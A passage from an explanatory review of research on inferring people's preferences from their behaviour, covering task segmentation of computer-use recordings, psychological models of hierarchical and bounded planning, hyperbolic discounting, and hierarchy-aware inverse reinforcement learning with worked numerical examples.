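Separating the tasks is harder because people leave a task and return to it later. The program keeps a short summary of each task it has found, with a list of names that identify it, such as those of files, people and web addresses. It assigns each new activity to the closest task, or starts a new task if none fits. The names help because one task can look very different from one window to the next. In one example, a website for a user study appears both as a folder of code and as a web address with a different name. When the recording ends, the program reviews all the tasks and merges any that have the same objective.

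Finally, the program builds two descriptions of each task. One is a tree of goals, with the task at the top, subgoals below it and the observed activities at the bottom. The other is a procedure that gives the order of the steps, including any that the person repeated for each item in a set or until something worked. The program builds the two separately and then combines them. Combining them moved the boundaries of 64.5% of the subgoals in the tree, so a tree built without the procedure often divides the task in the wrong places.

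### How well the program recovered the tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested the program on 38 of the sessions that Wang and colleagues had recorded, which cover 15 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Each session contains only one task, so the researchers spliced sessions together to test whether the program could separate tasks. For each of the 126 test recordings, they took 2 to 15 sessions, cut each session into two to four pieces and shuffled the pieces.

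The program's grouping scored 0.974 against the true one on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of activities belongs together. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On average, the program's count of the tasks was off by about half a task.

A separate test measured how faithfully the program described each unspliced session. A language model acting as judge rated 74.9% of the program's step descriptions accurate, compared with 30.3% for Wang and colleagues' workflow summaries. A second judge, a model from another company, gave 87.8% and 68.6%, which reduced the program's lead from 45 points to 19. When the researchers ran the program three more times, the first judge's rating averaged 69%.

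Jiang and colleagues also checked a sample of the task labels from the spliced recordings by hand. They give the sample size as 1,107, but their counts add up to 1,000, which is the total they use for the percentages. About 87% of the labels had no relevant error. The most common error, at 6.8%, was to label part of a task as a task of its own, for example when someone cleaned data before analysing it. This error is a particular concern when inferring preferences, because it makes a step towards a goal look like a separate goal.

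In about a third of these cases, the workers were browsing for personal reasons, which the researchers count as an error because it wasn't part of the assigned task. But this browsing is the only activity in the recordings that nobody paid the workers to do, so it may reveal more about what they want than the rest of the session.

Mistakes near the top of a goal tree also spread to the levels below. When the program gave a goal the wrong scope, 83% of the subgoals directly below it failed the judge's checks, compared with 24% otherwise. The program did worse when people were fixing errors or exploring, which happened in nearly all the sessions. The first judge accepted the boundaries of about 60% of subgoals in those stretches, compared with 79% in straightforward stretches of work.

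*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that boundaries were hard to place. It presents a program that labels recordings at several levels, and compares the program's output with hand labels for 30 recordings containing 2,342 actions. The researchers inspected 136 errors at the level of methods, such as searching or editing. In 93.4% of them, the program had grouped the actions differently from the human annotator. In the other 6.6%, it had drawn the same boundaries but chosen the wrong label. Some of the disagreements have no right answer. For example, opening one browser, closing it, opening another and searching could reasonably be one search or several steps.

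### What the spliced recordings leave out

The score of 0.974 is impressive, but tasks were easier to separate in this test than they would be in an ordinary working day. The tasks in a spliced recording came from different, unconnected workers. Most pairs of tasks shared an application, so the program couldn't rely on that to tell them apart. However, a real person's tasks also share files, contacts and deadlines, and often one leads to another. The researchers cut the sessions at random points, whereas people tend to switch tasks for a reason, such as waiting for a reply. Every piece also contained at least ten activities, so the test excluded brief interruptions such as a ten-second glance at a message.

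A more serious limitation is that every activity in the test has exactly one correct task, and the program is built on the same assumption. Russell's author violates this assumption by reading about preference elicitation for both an essay and a lecture. The program would have to assign the reading to one of them, and an observer using its output would see no evidence in the reading for the other. Goldman and colleagues' model allows shared steps, but only for plans in the library. A program that separated tasks equally well but let an activity belong to two of them would be more useful for inferring preferences.

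### Does the structure help a machine follow a demonstration?

One practical reason to recover subgoals is to teach a machine from an example. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested this with 85 tasks in Google Slides. An AI model received a description of each task, either alone or with a recorded demonstration. The demonstration was either a flat list of actions or the same actions grouped under named subgoals, and some versions had further labels. The model attempted each task three times in each of five conditions, for a total of 1,275 runs.

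For the 42 tasks with precise descriptions, the demonstrations made no significant difference. The other 43 had vague descriptions, such as making a slide look more professional. The model passed 76.7% of these without a demonstration, 86.0% with a flat one and 90.7% with a grouped one. The difference between a grouped demonstration and none has a reported p-value of 0.034. Grouped and flat demonstrations differ by only two tasks, and the researchers report no significance test for that difference. The paper's subtitle, *Hierarchical Structure Beats Flat Action Logs*, is therefore stronger than the evidence. The results also come from a single model and a single application.

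The two tasks do suggest how grouping might help. In both, the model succeeded with no demonstration but failed when given a flat list of steps as a demonstration. In one task, making a title and subtitle consistent, the flat list mixed the steps for the title with those for the subtitle, and the model confused them. Named subgoals kept the two sets of steps separate.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they turned their task models into written instructions for a small AI model. The model solved 18.6% of new tasks with these instructions, compared with 14.3% with instructions from the next best source.

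Neither result shows that a model inferred what anyone wanted. Xing and colleagues counted a vague task as passed if the model made any reasonable change. A slide could pass as "more professional" even if the person who gave the demonstration would hate its style.

### The reason for the task

Recovering a task's structure does not by itself reveal why the person wanted it done. Wang and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork and told them what to do. If a worker builds a landing page for a company, the goal tree has the landing page at the top and looks the same whether the worker wanted the fee, a good rating or practice in design. Jiang and colleagues instruct their program to describe goals in a "user-agnostic" way, which makes sense if other people will reuse the procedure, but it leaves out whatever was particular to the person who did the task.

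The warehouse model has the same gap. It gives every worker 100 points for reaching the destination and infers only which items they had to collect on the way. Kautz also ran into this problem, because his theory needs a set of plans that serve no further plan, so that the program can stop looking for explanations when it reaches one. He admits that such plans may be hard to define in general, and that "stay alive" is perhaps the only one.

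To infer more about a person's preferences, the observer also needs to know their alternatives. Fetching item 5 reveals more about a worker's preferences if they could have fetched item 4 for half the effort. But recordings seldom contain the alternatives someone turned down, so Jiang and colleagues leave choices between alternatives out of their procedures. The observer has to reconstruct the alternatives from a model of how the person plans, including which ones the person would have thought of.

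## Modelling how people actually plan

To reconstruct the alternatives a person had in mind, an observer needs a planning model that resembles how people plan. A flat softmax choice model doesn't meet this requirement, since it has no subgoals and treats every mistake as independent. One proposal is therefore that researchers first use cognitive science to model how preferences produce behaviour, and then invert that model to infer preferences from behaviour.

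Russell comes close to this proposal, but his 2019 slides list "inverting human cognition" alongside practical work on assistants, robots and cars, rather than as something to finish first.

The argument for a strict order is that one action can support opposite conclusions under different planning models. In the earlier example, setting off by car was evidence against the distant meeting under a flat model but evidence for it under a nested one. An observer who doesn't know which model is right can't trust either conclusion. But nobody has a complete account of human planning, so a strict order could mean waiting indefinitely. Whether to insist on one depends on whether a partial account is good enough, that is, whether getting one more part of human planning right usually brings an observer closer to knowing the person's preferences.

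For the student who reads course notes every evening, a planning model would have to specify at least four things:

- which subgoals the student forms, such as passing the exam or just finishing the chapter
- which options they consider, since they may never have thought of an apprenticeship
- how far ahead they look
- what would make them drop the course

### People reuse the parts they already have

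Psychologists usually can't observe subgoals directly, so they infer them from signs such as pauses between groups of actions. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) instead had people write their plans down. Participants programmed a robot to walk around a grid and light all the blue squares. They could use five basic instructions, such as "walk" and "turn left", and define up to four subroutines, which are named sequences of instructions that a program can call repeatedly. A subroutine is much like an option, so each program showed how the participant had divided up the task.

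The researchers paid participants a bonus for short programs. Of the 193 people who finished the ten tasks, they analysed data from the 171 with little or no training in programming. They compared two standard explanations of how people organise plans. One is that people choose the plan with the shortest description, and the other is that they choose the plan that needs the fewest actions.

Neither program length nor the number of actions explains which program people chose in one of the tasks. The most common program, written by 59 people, had 13 instructions and made the robot take 18 actions. Only one person wrote a program that also had 13 instructions but needed just 15 actions. The popular program used a single subroutine three times, while the rare one used its subroutine twice. In another task, 19 people wrote a program of 16 instructions and only 3 wrote an equivalent one of 15,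 even though the shorter program earned more money.

Correa and colleagues explain this as a preference for reuse. Their model is closely related to the Chinese restaurant process, which Nakahashi and colleagues used for lists of items. If a plan has already called subroutines n times in total, and subroutine k on n_k of those occasions, then:

P(the next call is to subroutine k) = n_k ÷ (n + α)

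As in the warehouse model, α sets how readily something new starts. With α at 2.5, close to one of the fitted values, a plan's only subroutine has a 29% chance of being the next one called after one use, and a 55% chance after three. The researchers compared models by BIC, a score that measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better.

| What people are assumed to favour | BIC |
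|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 43,419 |
| Short programs | 33,582 |
| Few actions | 31,769 |
| Short programs and few actions | 30,549 |
| Reuse | 26,987 |
| Reuse and few actions | 25,680 |

The task may have encouraged reuse, since the screen showed empty subroutines to fill in. The researchers also tidied the programs before analysing them, and one step rewrote 13% of them to use their subroutines wherever possible. This could have exaggerated the effect, although the results were similar without the tidying.

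If people plan this way in daily life, some of their choices will reflect what they already know how to do. Someone who drives to work every day might buy groceries next to the office, even though a shop nearer home is cheaper, because the drive is a familiar part of their plans. Under a planning model without reuse, this choice would be evidence that they like the shop by the office.

### People choose subgoals that make planning easier

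Other experiments address where subgoals come from. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone who wants to get from work to the post office and has never made that trip. They know how to reach a café that is roughly on the way, and the route from the café is easy to work out. Going by way of the café may take longer, but it saves thought. In the researchers' theory, a person scores each leg of a plan by its length and by the computation needed to find it:

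Value of a leg = −(number of steps) − (time spent planning it)

The best subgoals are those that give the highest total value, averaged over all the trips the person might have to make.

To test the theory, the researchers had people learn small maps of eight places. Icons represented the places at random positions around a circle, so distance on the screen was no help. While travelling, participants could see only the connections from the place they were in. After 30 trips, with some very short ones in between, they answered questions such as which place they would visit on the way from A to B. The analysis covers 806 people and 30 maps.

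The researchers compared several theories of what purpose subgoals serve. The theory that best predicted people's answers was that subgoals reduce the computation needed for planning, assuming people search one step ahead, then two, and so on until they find the goal. The other theories included ones in which people look for clusters of connected places or for a compact description of the best routes. A simple rule, which ranks each place by how often it lies on the shortest routes between other places, predicted the answers even better. Since this rule and the best theory mostly pick the same subgoals, people may be using something like the rule as a shortcut. It is unclear how, because applying the rule exactly requires finding the shortest route between every pair of places.

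Participants' answers were only loosely related to the routes they had taken. Where several routes were equally short, participants had taken one through the subgoal they later named in 75.4% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The relationship was weak partly because of the study's design, since participants made the trips minutes before answering the questions and were still learning the map. Even so, an observer who saw only the routes would have had little evidence of their subgoals.

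This research weakens one of the best kinds of evidence in the warehouse example, where a single detour almost proved that a worker wanted an item. Suppose the direct route to the post office takes 10 steps and 25 units of planning, while the route through the café takes 12 steps and 13 units. Their values are −35 and −25, so the person goes through the café, even if they have no interest in coffee. An observer who counts only steps sees two extra steps and infers that the person wanted something at the café. An observer could make the same mistake about the hub in the four-state example, which an agent might visit often because it is a convenient place to plan from.

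### The options that come to mind

Correa and colleagues cite earlier research in which people mostly considered possibilities that had been likely or successful in the past. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) describe evidence that people who reach an unpromising step while thinking ahead also tend to discard everything that would follow from it. A student might reject medicine because the first year looks grim, without considering what being a doctor would be like.

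People may not even plan with the whole situation in mind. *A space of goals* (2022) describes an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which people found their way around obstacles on a grid. They planned with a simplified picture of the grid.

The usual IRL calculation assumes that a person compared every available action, so an observer who relies on it can mistake ignorance of an option for dislike of it. Suppose a student enrols for a degree, and the observer initially thinks they are equally likely to prefer the degree or an apprenticeship. If the student compared the two and would pick the one they prefer 88% of the time, enrolling raises the probability that they prefer the degree to 88%. Now suppose there is only a 30% chance that the student thought of the apprenticeship at all. A student who would have preferred it still enrols with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.74. One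 who prefers the degree enrols with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.88, or about 0.96. The observer should then be only 57% confident that the student prefers the degree.

### How far ahead people look

According to the classic studies of chess that Eluchans and colleagues review, top players look ahead 3.6 to 5.4 moves on average, though one study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8. These averages don't show whether people plan to a fixed depth or adjust the depth to the problem.

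Eluchans and colleagues tested this with a phone game. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path that collected every gem on a grid without crossing the same point twice. In some problems, a player could go to the nearest gem each time. In others, this led to a dead end, and the player had to plan as many as eight gems ahead. The researchers wrote eight versions of a planning program, each looking a different number of gems ahead, from one to eight, and compared them with the path each player took before first turning back. They analysed the 65 people who had attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems.

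For each level of difficulty, the best match was the program that looked only as far ahead as the problem required. People seem to plan only as deeply as they need to, at least if they like puzzles enough to attempt 80 of them. The experiment measured depth in gems, which are subgoals, rather than in single movements. This suits nested plans, where looking three subgoals ahead could mean looking years ahead.

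People look less far ahead in a situation they have never met before. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the players. The games were variations on tic-tac-toe, with different boards and rules for winning. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and judged how likely the first player was to win. The researchers predicted these judgements with a program that imagines about six games, in each of which the players look only one step ahead and choose by softmax. (The "flat" in the title refers to this shallow search.)

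The program's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, which is about as much as any model could explain, given how much people disagreed. A program modelled on expert players, which looked about five steps ahead and used a more sophisticated method to evaluate positions, accounted for 65%. One that simulated random moves accounted for 47%. These figures are for judgements about games, but the researchers report that the same shallow program also generally captures the moves beginners make.

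An observer who assumes the wrong planning depth will misread people. Suppose a player in the gem game takes the nearest gem and gets stuck. If the observer assumes the player planned the whole route, the best explanation is that the player wanted that gem most. But if the player was looking only one gem ahead, the observer can infer only that the gem was close. Since depth varies with the problem and with experience, a planning model can't use a fixed depth.

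### When people reconsider

An observer also needs to know what makes people give up the higher-level commitments that Russell describes. Without this, the observer can't tell whether someone who stays on a course still wants the degree or hasn't thought about it since enrolling.

*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (2015) inferred, from the paths people chose across a display, how many steps ahead each person looked and how many steps they took before replanning. People who looked further ahead replanned less often, as one would expect if they had a limited amount of computation to spend on each step. Looking one step further doubles the number of paths to compare and makes each one longer, so a person who spends no more effort per step has to keep the same plan for more than twice as long. Sticking to a plan can thus save effort. The experiment didn't test long-term plans,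 but if the same is true of them, people would review their most elaborate plans least, and years of persistence would be weaker evidence of a preference than they appear.

People also drop plans because their priorities shift as a moment of choice approaches. Psychologists describe this with hyperbolic discounting, a model that divides the value of something d days away by 1 + k × d, where a larger k means a more impatient person. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

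### Alice and the unfinished paper

Steinhardt and Evans show what an observer loses by ignoring how people actually plan. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working on it causes her 1 unit of tedium, and finishing it brings a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She puts the paper off for eight days and writes it on the ninth. The observer knows how tedious she finds the work and has to infer R, which represents how much she cares.

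An ideally rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, because nothing improves by waiting. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with a model of this kind that allowed for random mistakes. After six days of Alice putting the paper off, the model gave a very high probability that finishing it was worth less to her than the effort. When she wrote it on the last day, the model treated the whole record as noise, and after nine days of data its estimate of R was close to where it had started.

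Their second model allowed for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically, without assuming that she does. It never became confident that she didn't care.

Someone who cares can behave like this. Suppose, for example, that R is 2.5 and arrives the day after she finishes, and that k is 1. Writing the paper today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Writing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same choice every day until the ninth, when she can't wait any longer and 0.25 is better than nothing. If she were patient, she would value the finished paper at two and a half times the effort of writing it, and would have started at once.

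The first model goes wrong because it treats each delay as an independent random choice. In a softmax model, a person who cares about the paper should be roughly indifferent between working today and working tomorrow, so each delay has a probability of about a half. Six delays in a row have a probability of about 1 in 64, while someone who doesn't care would delay nearly every time. If the observer began with even odds, the probability that Alice cares falls to about 2%. An assistant program using this model might reasonably take the paper off her calendar on day six. Steinhardt and Evans add that the gap between the two models would grow with a longer deadline, and many large projects have deadlines much further off than nine days.

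### Comparing a psychological model with human judgement

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a fuller model of this kind and compared its inferences with people's. The model's agents may have false beliefs, and may discount the future in one of two ways. "Naive" agents expect to stick to their plans and are surprised by temptation, while "sophisticated" agents foresee it. The model jointly infers an agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make random errors from a record of its actions.

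In the main example, an agent walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive agent takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Someone who wanted doughnuts all along would have had little reason to take this path, because the other branch was nearer. A sophisticated agent with similar tastes takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnut shop. Under a flat model with only random errors, both routes would have to count as odd mistakes.

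The researchers then showed these paths to people. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café twice rated several explanations of its path. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive path and avoiding temptation highest for the other. In the second, 31 people explained one path and 40 the other in their own words, knowing nothing about the agent's tastes or beliefs. The three most likely explanations for each path were the same for the people and the model. In both cases, temptation ranked below simple preferences and false beliefs, such as the agent not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop.

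In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat doughnuts on two trips out of three and go to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought it did. A model that left out temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

With 50 people, 54% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but the result does show that many people will infer a preference for the option someone chose less often. Their inferences can't be checked, because the agent was imaginary and had no preferences. People might share the model's mistakes, as they might have in the warehouse experiment. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

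### Building the model or learning it

Evans and colleagues took each part of their model from psychology. Such a model needs little data, and an observer can apply it to situations nobody has recorded. But it contains only the mistakes that somebody thought to include, and every addition gives the observer another way to explain the same actions. If the noodle shop in the example is closed, the long route might mean that the agent was avoiding doughnuts, or that it wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

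The alternative is to learn the planning model from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, and trained a neural network to imitate how these agents planned on small grids. They then used the network as the planning model to infer what the agents wanted.

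A learner of this kind needs extra information because different combinations of preferences and planning can produce the same behaviour, and it has been proved that behaviour alone can't determine which combination is right. In one version, Shah and colleagues first showed the network agents whose rewards were known. In the other, the network started from the assumption that the agents planned nearly optimally. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain. They recommend a middle course between learning everything and assuming everything.

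*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) is one such middle course. Laidlaw and Dragan assume that a person follows a single policy throughout and that better policies are more likely, whereas softmax draws each action separately. A person with a bad policy repeats the same kind of mistake, and an observer can learn to expect it during a single session. This would help with the chess player who never looks at the opponent's replies. In a cooperative cooking game, the method predicted people's behaviour about as well as models trained by imitation on far more data.

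The experiments on hierarchical planning suggest combining psychology and data in a similar way. The form of the reuse model came from psychology, and its parameters, including α, were estimated from the data. This looks more promising for inferring preferences than pure learning, which tends to produce models like the next-action predictors described earlier. Those models don't separate what people want from how they plan.

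The success of partial models also suggests that researchers don't need a complete science of human planning before they can start inferring preferences. The model that included hyperbolic discounting was far from a complete account of Alice's mind, but it avoided a serious mistake about what she wanted. An observer can start with the parts of human planning that matter most for the question, as long as they can tell when another part is missing.

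### People who are still learning

Nearly all these models assume that the person already knows what they like and how to get it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its example is someone who tries several genres of film before finding out that they like thrillers best. A recommendation program that treated the early choices as informed would misjudge the person's taste.

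The paper is purely mathematical and considers two kinds of learner. The first is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with making the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can identify such a learner's favourite action by guessing that it is the one they took last. Over time, these guesses do almost as well as the learner's own choices. But the observer can't in general work out how the learner values the other actions. A person who watches only thrillers might care for nothing else, or might like all genres equally, and both are consistent with having no regrets. To work out the trade-offs that make up a preference, the observer needs to see the learner sometimes choose their second- and third-best options.

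The second kind of learner does this. They choose by softmax from their current estimates of what each action is worth, and the estimates approach the truth. The observer can then work backwards from how often the learner has taken each action:

Value of an action = (log of its frequency − average log frequency) ÷ β, plus a constant

If someone's choices are 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% westerns, and β is 1, then thrillers are worth 0.69 more to them than comedies, and comedies are worth 1.10 more than westerns. The early experiments distort these frequencies, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error still shrinks as the record grows, as long as the person learns fast enough and keeps trying every action. The observer also has to know β.

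These conditions are more likely to hold when people choose films than when they choose careers. The learners in the paper find out their reward after every action, whereas a student may not know for years whether a course was worth taking. When there are many states, the guarantee also depends on how often the learner has been in each state, and most people choose a degree only once. Someone halfway through a long plan may be pursuing a result they have never experienced, so even a perfect inference from their actions would show only what they expect to like.

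### Laboratory minutes and real years

One objection to using these experiments is that they were short. Participants had a minute for each gem puzzle, and the study of subgoals took about 17 minutes. Real plans can last for years, during which people take advice, forget things, fall ill and change their minds. Russell notes that preferences seem to change with experience, so someone may finish a degree wanting different things than when they started it. He also mentions in his slides the effect of emotions on behaviour, which none of these experiments were designed to study.

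The experimenters also told participants what to aim for, either lighting the squares or reaching a place on the map, so the results concern how people pursue a goal and not how they come to have one. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), which studied games that people made up themselves, describes existing models as "still far from capturing the richness of everyday human goals".

The main finding, that people's choices of subgoals reflect the effort of planning, should hold more strongly for longer plans, which have far more possibilities to search. It held even on a map of eight places, which is small enough to search exhaustively. A four-year degree is too large to plan without subgoals. Long plans also consist of short ones. Someone deciding how to spend the next hour of revision faces a problem about as large as those in the laboratory, so a model of short plans already covers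 the lower levels of a longer plan.

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory, using a large collection of games that people chose to play. Players thought longer when they stood to gain more from further thought. This is roughly what we would expect from the experiments on planning effort, though the planning still took place over minutes.

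This reply is convincing about the form of a planning model, but much less so about its details at the upper levels. Someone planning a career can write the plan down and return to it, which eases the limits on memory and computation that shape behaviour in a one-minute puzzle. They can also adopt a plan designed by others. A university divides a degree into years, courses and exams, so a student's subgoals may reflect the university's timetable more than the student's own planning costs. An observer would also learn most about what the student wants from these upper levels.

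Researchers could test this by fitting a planning model to people's behaviour on short tasks, then checking whether it predicts when the same people revise or abandon plans that last for months. This would require longer records of more people than those described earlier.

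## Computing preferences from a model of nested planning

To infer preferences, an observer has to use a planning model to work out how probable each candidate reward function makes the recorded actions. With a flat model, this takes one probability per action. It is harder with a nested model because the record shows the person's actions but not the decisions behind them. A driver's left turn might be a fresh decision or a step in a plan chosen ten minutes earlier.

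Cundy and Filan's *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method to people who plan with options. In one example, a traveler crosses a city by taxi without ever thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, and someone using a flat model might conclude that the traveler likes sitting in taxis.

### Adding up the hidden decisions

Cundy and Filan's planning model uses the softmax formula given earlier, with options, including one-step options, in place of actions. Here Q is calculated as if the person will keep choosing by softmax, mistakes included, rather than perfectly. In the model, people can also carry out an option more reliably than they choose among options, because options represent practised skills.

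To score a candidate reward function, the method:

1. computes Q for every option in every state
2. finds every sequence of options that could have produced the recorded actions
3. multiplies together the probabilities of the choices in each sequence, and the probability that those options would lead to exactly the recorded actions
4. adds up the results for all the sequences.

As a formula:

P(actions | R) = the sum over option sequences of P(actions | sequence) × P(sequence | R)

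Suppose a driver goes from home to the corner and then to work, and only two sequences of decisions could have produced this route. The driver either chose "drive to work" at home, with probability 0.5, or chose the step to the corner (0.2) and then the step to work (0.4). The total probability of the route is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58. The observer can't be sure which sequence occurred, but the single decision accounts for about 86% of the total. A different reward function would change all three probabilities and therefore the total.

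The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the length of the record. If an option can cover any stretch of the record, the person may or may not have made a decision at each point between two steps, so a record of n steps has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences. That is 32 for six steps and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred. Cundy and Filan describe this growth as a serious obstacle because their procedure lists the sequences one at a time. They considered dropping improbable sequences along the way, but this is safe only if the planning model is accurate enough to identify them.

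An observer can, however, add up the sequences without listing them. For each point in the record, the observer needs only one running total, the probability of reaching that point by any sequence. Each total combines the totals for earlier points with the probability of choosing an option that covers the stretch in between. A hundred-step record has only 5,050 such stretches. This works because each new choice in the model depends only on the current state. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) uses this kind of calculation to learn options from demonstrations, including people's demonstrations of surgical tasks.

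The problem is harder when the observer doesn't know which options the person has. Each option needs a rule for what to do in every state. On a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, there are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, such rules, and the observer has to consider sets of them.

### A familiar route

A simplified calculation shows how much options can change an inference. A driver takes a familiar six-step route on five trips, although a four-step route exists. The driver may only want to arrive, or may enjoy a street on the familiar route enough that the route feels like three steps. With β at 1, a flat model compares the two routes again on each trip. A richer model adds a 90% chance that the driver doesn't consider the short route on any of the trips.

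| Observation and model | Probability if the driver only wants to arrive | Probability if the driver enjoys the street | Ratio in favour of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip, flat model | e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.119 | e⁻³ ÷ (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.731 | 6.1 |
| Five trips, flat model | 0.119⁵ = 0.000024 | 0.731⁵ = 0.209 | About 8,700 |
| Five trips, richer model | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.000024 = 0.900 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.209 = 0.921 | 1.02 |

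The flat model makes the observer almost certain that the driver enjoys the street. The richer model avoids this conclusion, which may well be false, but an observer who started out 50% sure would end up only 50.6% sure.

The ratio falls sharply even if there is only a 1% chance that the driver never considers the short route. It is then about 22, because a driver who never considers the short route is certain to take the familiar one all five times. The ratio also depends on whether the driver's failure to consider the short route persists across trips. If the driver instead had an independent 90% chance of overlooking it on each trip, the ratio would be 1.4.

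One trip by the short route would make the other five trips informative again, because it would show that the driver knows that route. Taken alone, the short trip is evidence against enjoyment, by about 3 to 1. But if the driver knew the short route all along, the six trips together favour enjoyment by about 2,650 to 1.

People seem to stay on familiar routes to avoid the effort of planning. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes earlier research in which people looking for shortcuts weighed the travel time they would save against the mental effort of planning a departure from a route they had learned.

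### The taxi world

Cundy and Filan first tested their method on a simulated taxi driver, who moves around a grid of 25 squares, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drops them at another. The driver loses 1 point for each move and 10 for a failed pick-up or drop-off, and earns 20 for a delivery. The driver can enter up to five of the squares without losing a point, perhaps because they have little traffic or because the driver enjoys them. The observer knows all of this except which squares they are. There are about 68,000 possible sets of these squares. Cundy and Filan give a figure of 6.7 million, which appears to count the same squares in different orders.

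The driver's options lead to squares near the landmarks. For example, a driver who knows the way to work might reach a landmark one square west of work by driving to work and then going west. When the observer knew the options, the method kept giving the true reward function a high probability as the number of trips grew. The flat model gave it a lower and lower probability, much as more dull days favoured the wrong model in the earlier example.

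In a harder version, the observer knew only that the driver had up to three options, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. This allows 697 sets of options. The program sampled reward functions and option sets together, moving at random between similar candidates and spending more time on those that explained the trips well. After five trips, it gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 under the flat model.

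Five trips were enough here but nearly useless in the familiar-route example, probably because the taxi's trips vary, while the driver in that example makes the same journey every time. The taxi can start on any square and travel between different landmarks, so a habit of passing through one square shows up in journeys where a pleasant street would not explain it.

The test was also favourable because the simulated driver planned as the model assumed, its options led to squares on the observer's list, and the observer knew β. The result shows that the calculation can recover preferences from nested plans, but not that people plan this way.

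### Wikispeedia

Cundy and Filan tested their program on human players of Wikispeedia, an online game of getting from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Given the first few clicks of a game, the program had to choose between the player's true target and another article the same number of clicks away, so guessing would be right half the time.

The model gave players options for reaching the articles that appeared most often in past games, such as *United States*, *Europe* and *Earth*. It fitted the games best with about 150 of these options. Cundy and Filan find this reasonable, since a typical player might know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of how people use Wikipedia, reports that players tend to start by jumping to articles with many links.

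Adding options raised the average accuracy from 62% to 66%. This is about as good as a method that compares the wording of articles, and below the best results from features other researchers had designed by hand for this game. An accuracy of 66% is respectable, since Cundy and Filan's program used only the links and past games, not the articles' text. But the gain was much smaller than in the taxi world.

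One reason may be that the model gives every player the same options. *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network* (2026) identifies players by their internet addresses and reports that the most active 10% account for half of the game's recorded paths, while just under half of players played only once. Someone who has played hundreds of times probably has their own routes.

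Cundy and Filan also left out every game in which the player used the back button, because the button would have complicated the model. This removed many of the clearest mistakes from the data, including moments when players realised a plan wasn't working.

### Inferring goals from plans that fail

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method in which backtracking and failure are central. It models a person who searches for a way to the goal but stops after exploring a limited number of possible states. The person then follows a partial plan to a promising state found in the search, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random. With the parameters used in the main tests, it averages about 38 states, while most of the test environments have 100,000 or more.

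The observer's program, sequential inverse plan search, keeps a collection of hypotheses, each of which combines a goal with a plan for reaching it. It then goes through the record one step at a time:

1. If a hypothetical plan has run out, the program extends it by the same kind of limited search.
2. It compares the next step of each plan with what the person did, and gives more weight to the hypotheses that match.
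3. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. It can also bring back a goal it had dropped or revise a plan from the point where it stopped matching.

*Building machines that better understand human goals* (Gordon, 2020) illustrates this with a friend who is cooking. The observer guesses the friend's next few steps, perhaps heating the oven and making dough for an apple pie, and keeps only the guesses that fit what the friend does. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, told Gordon that to infer people's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

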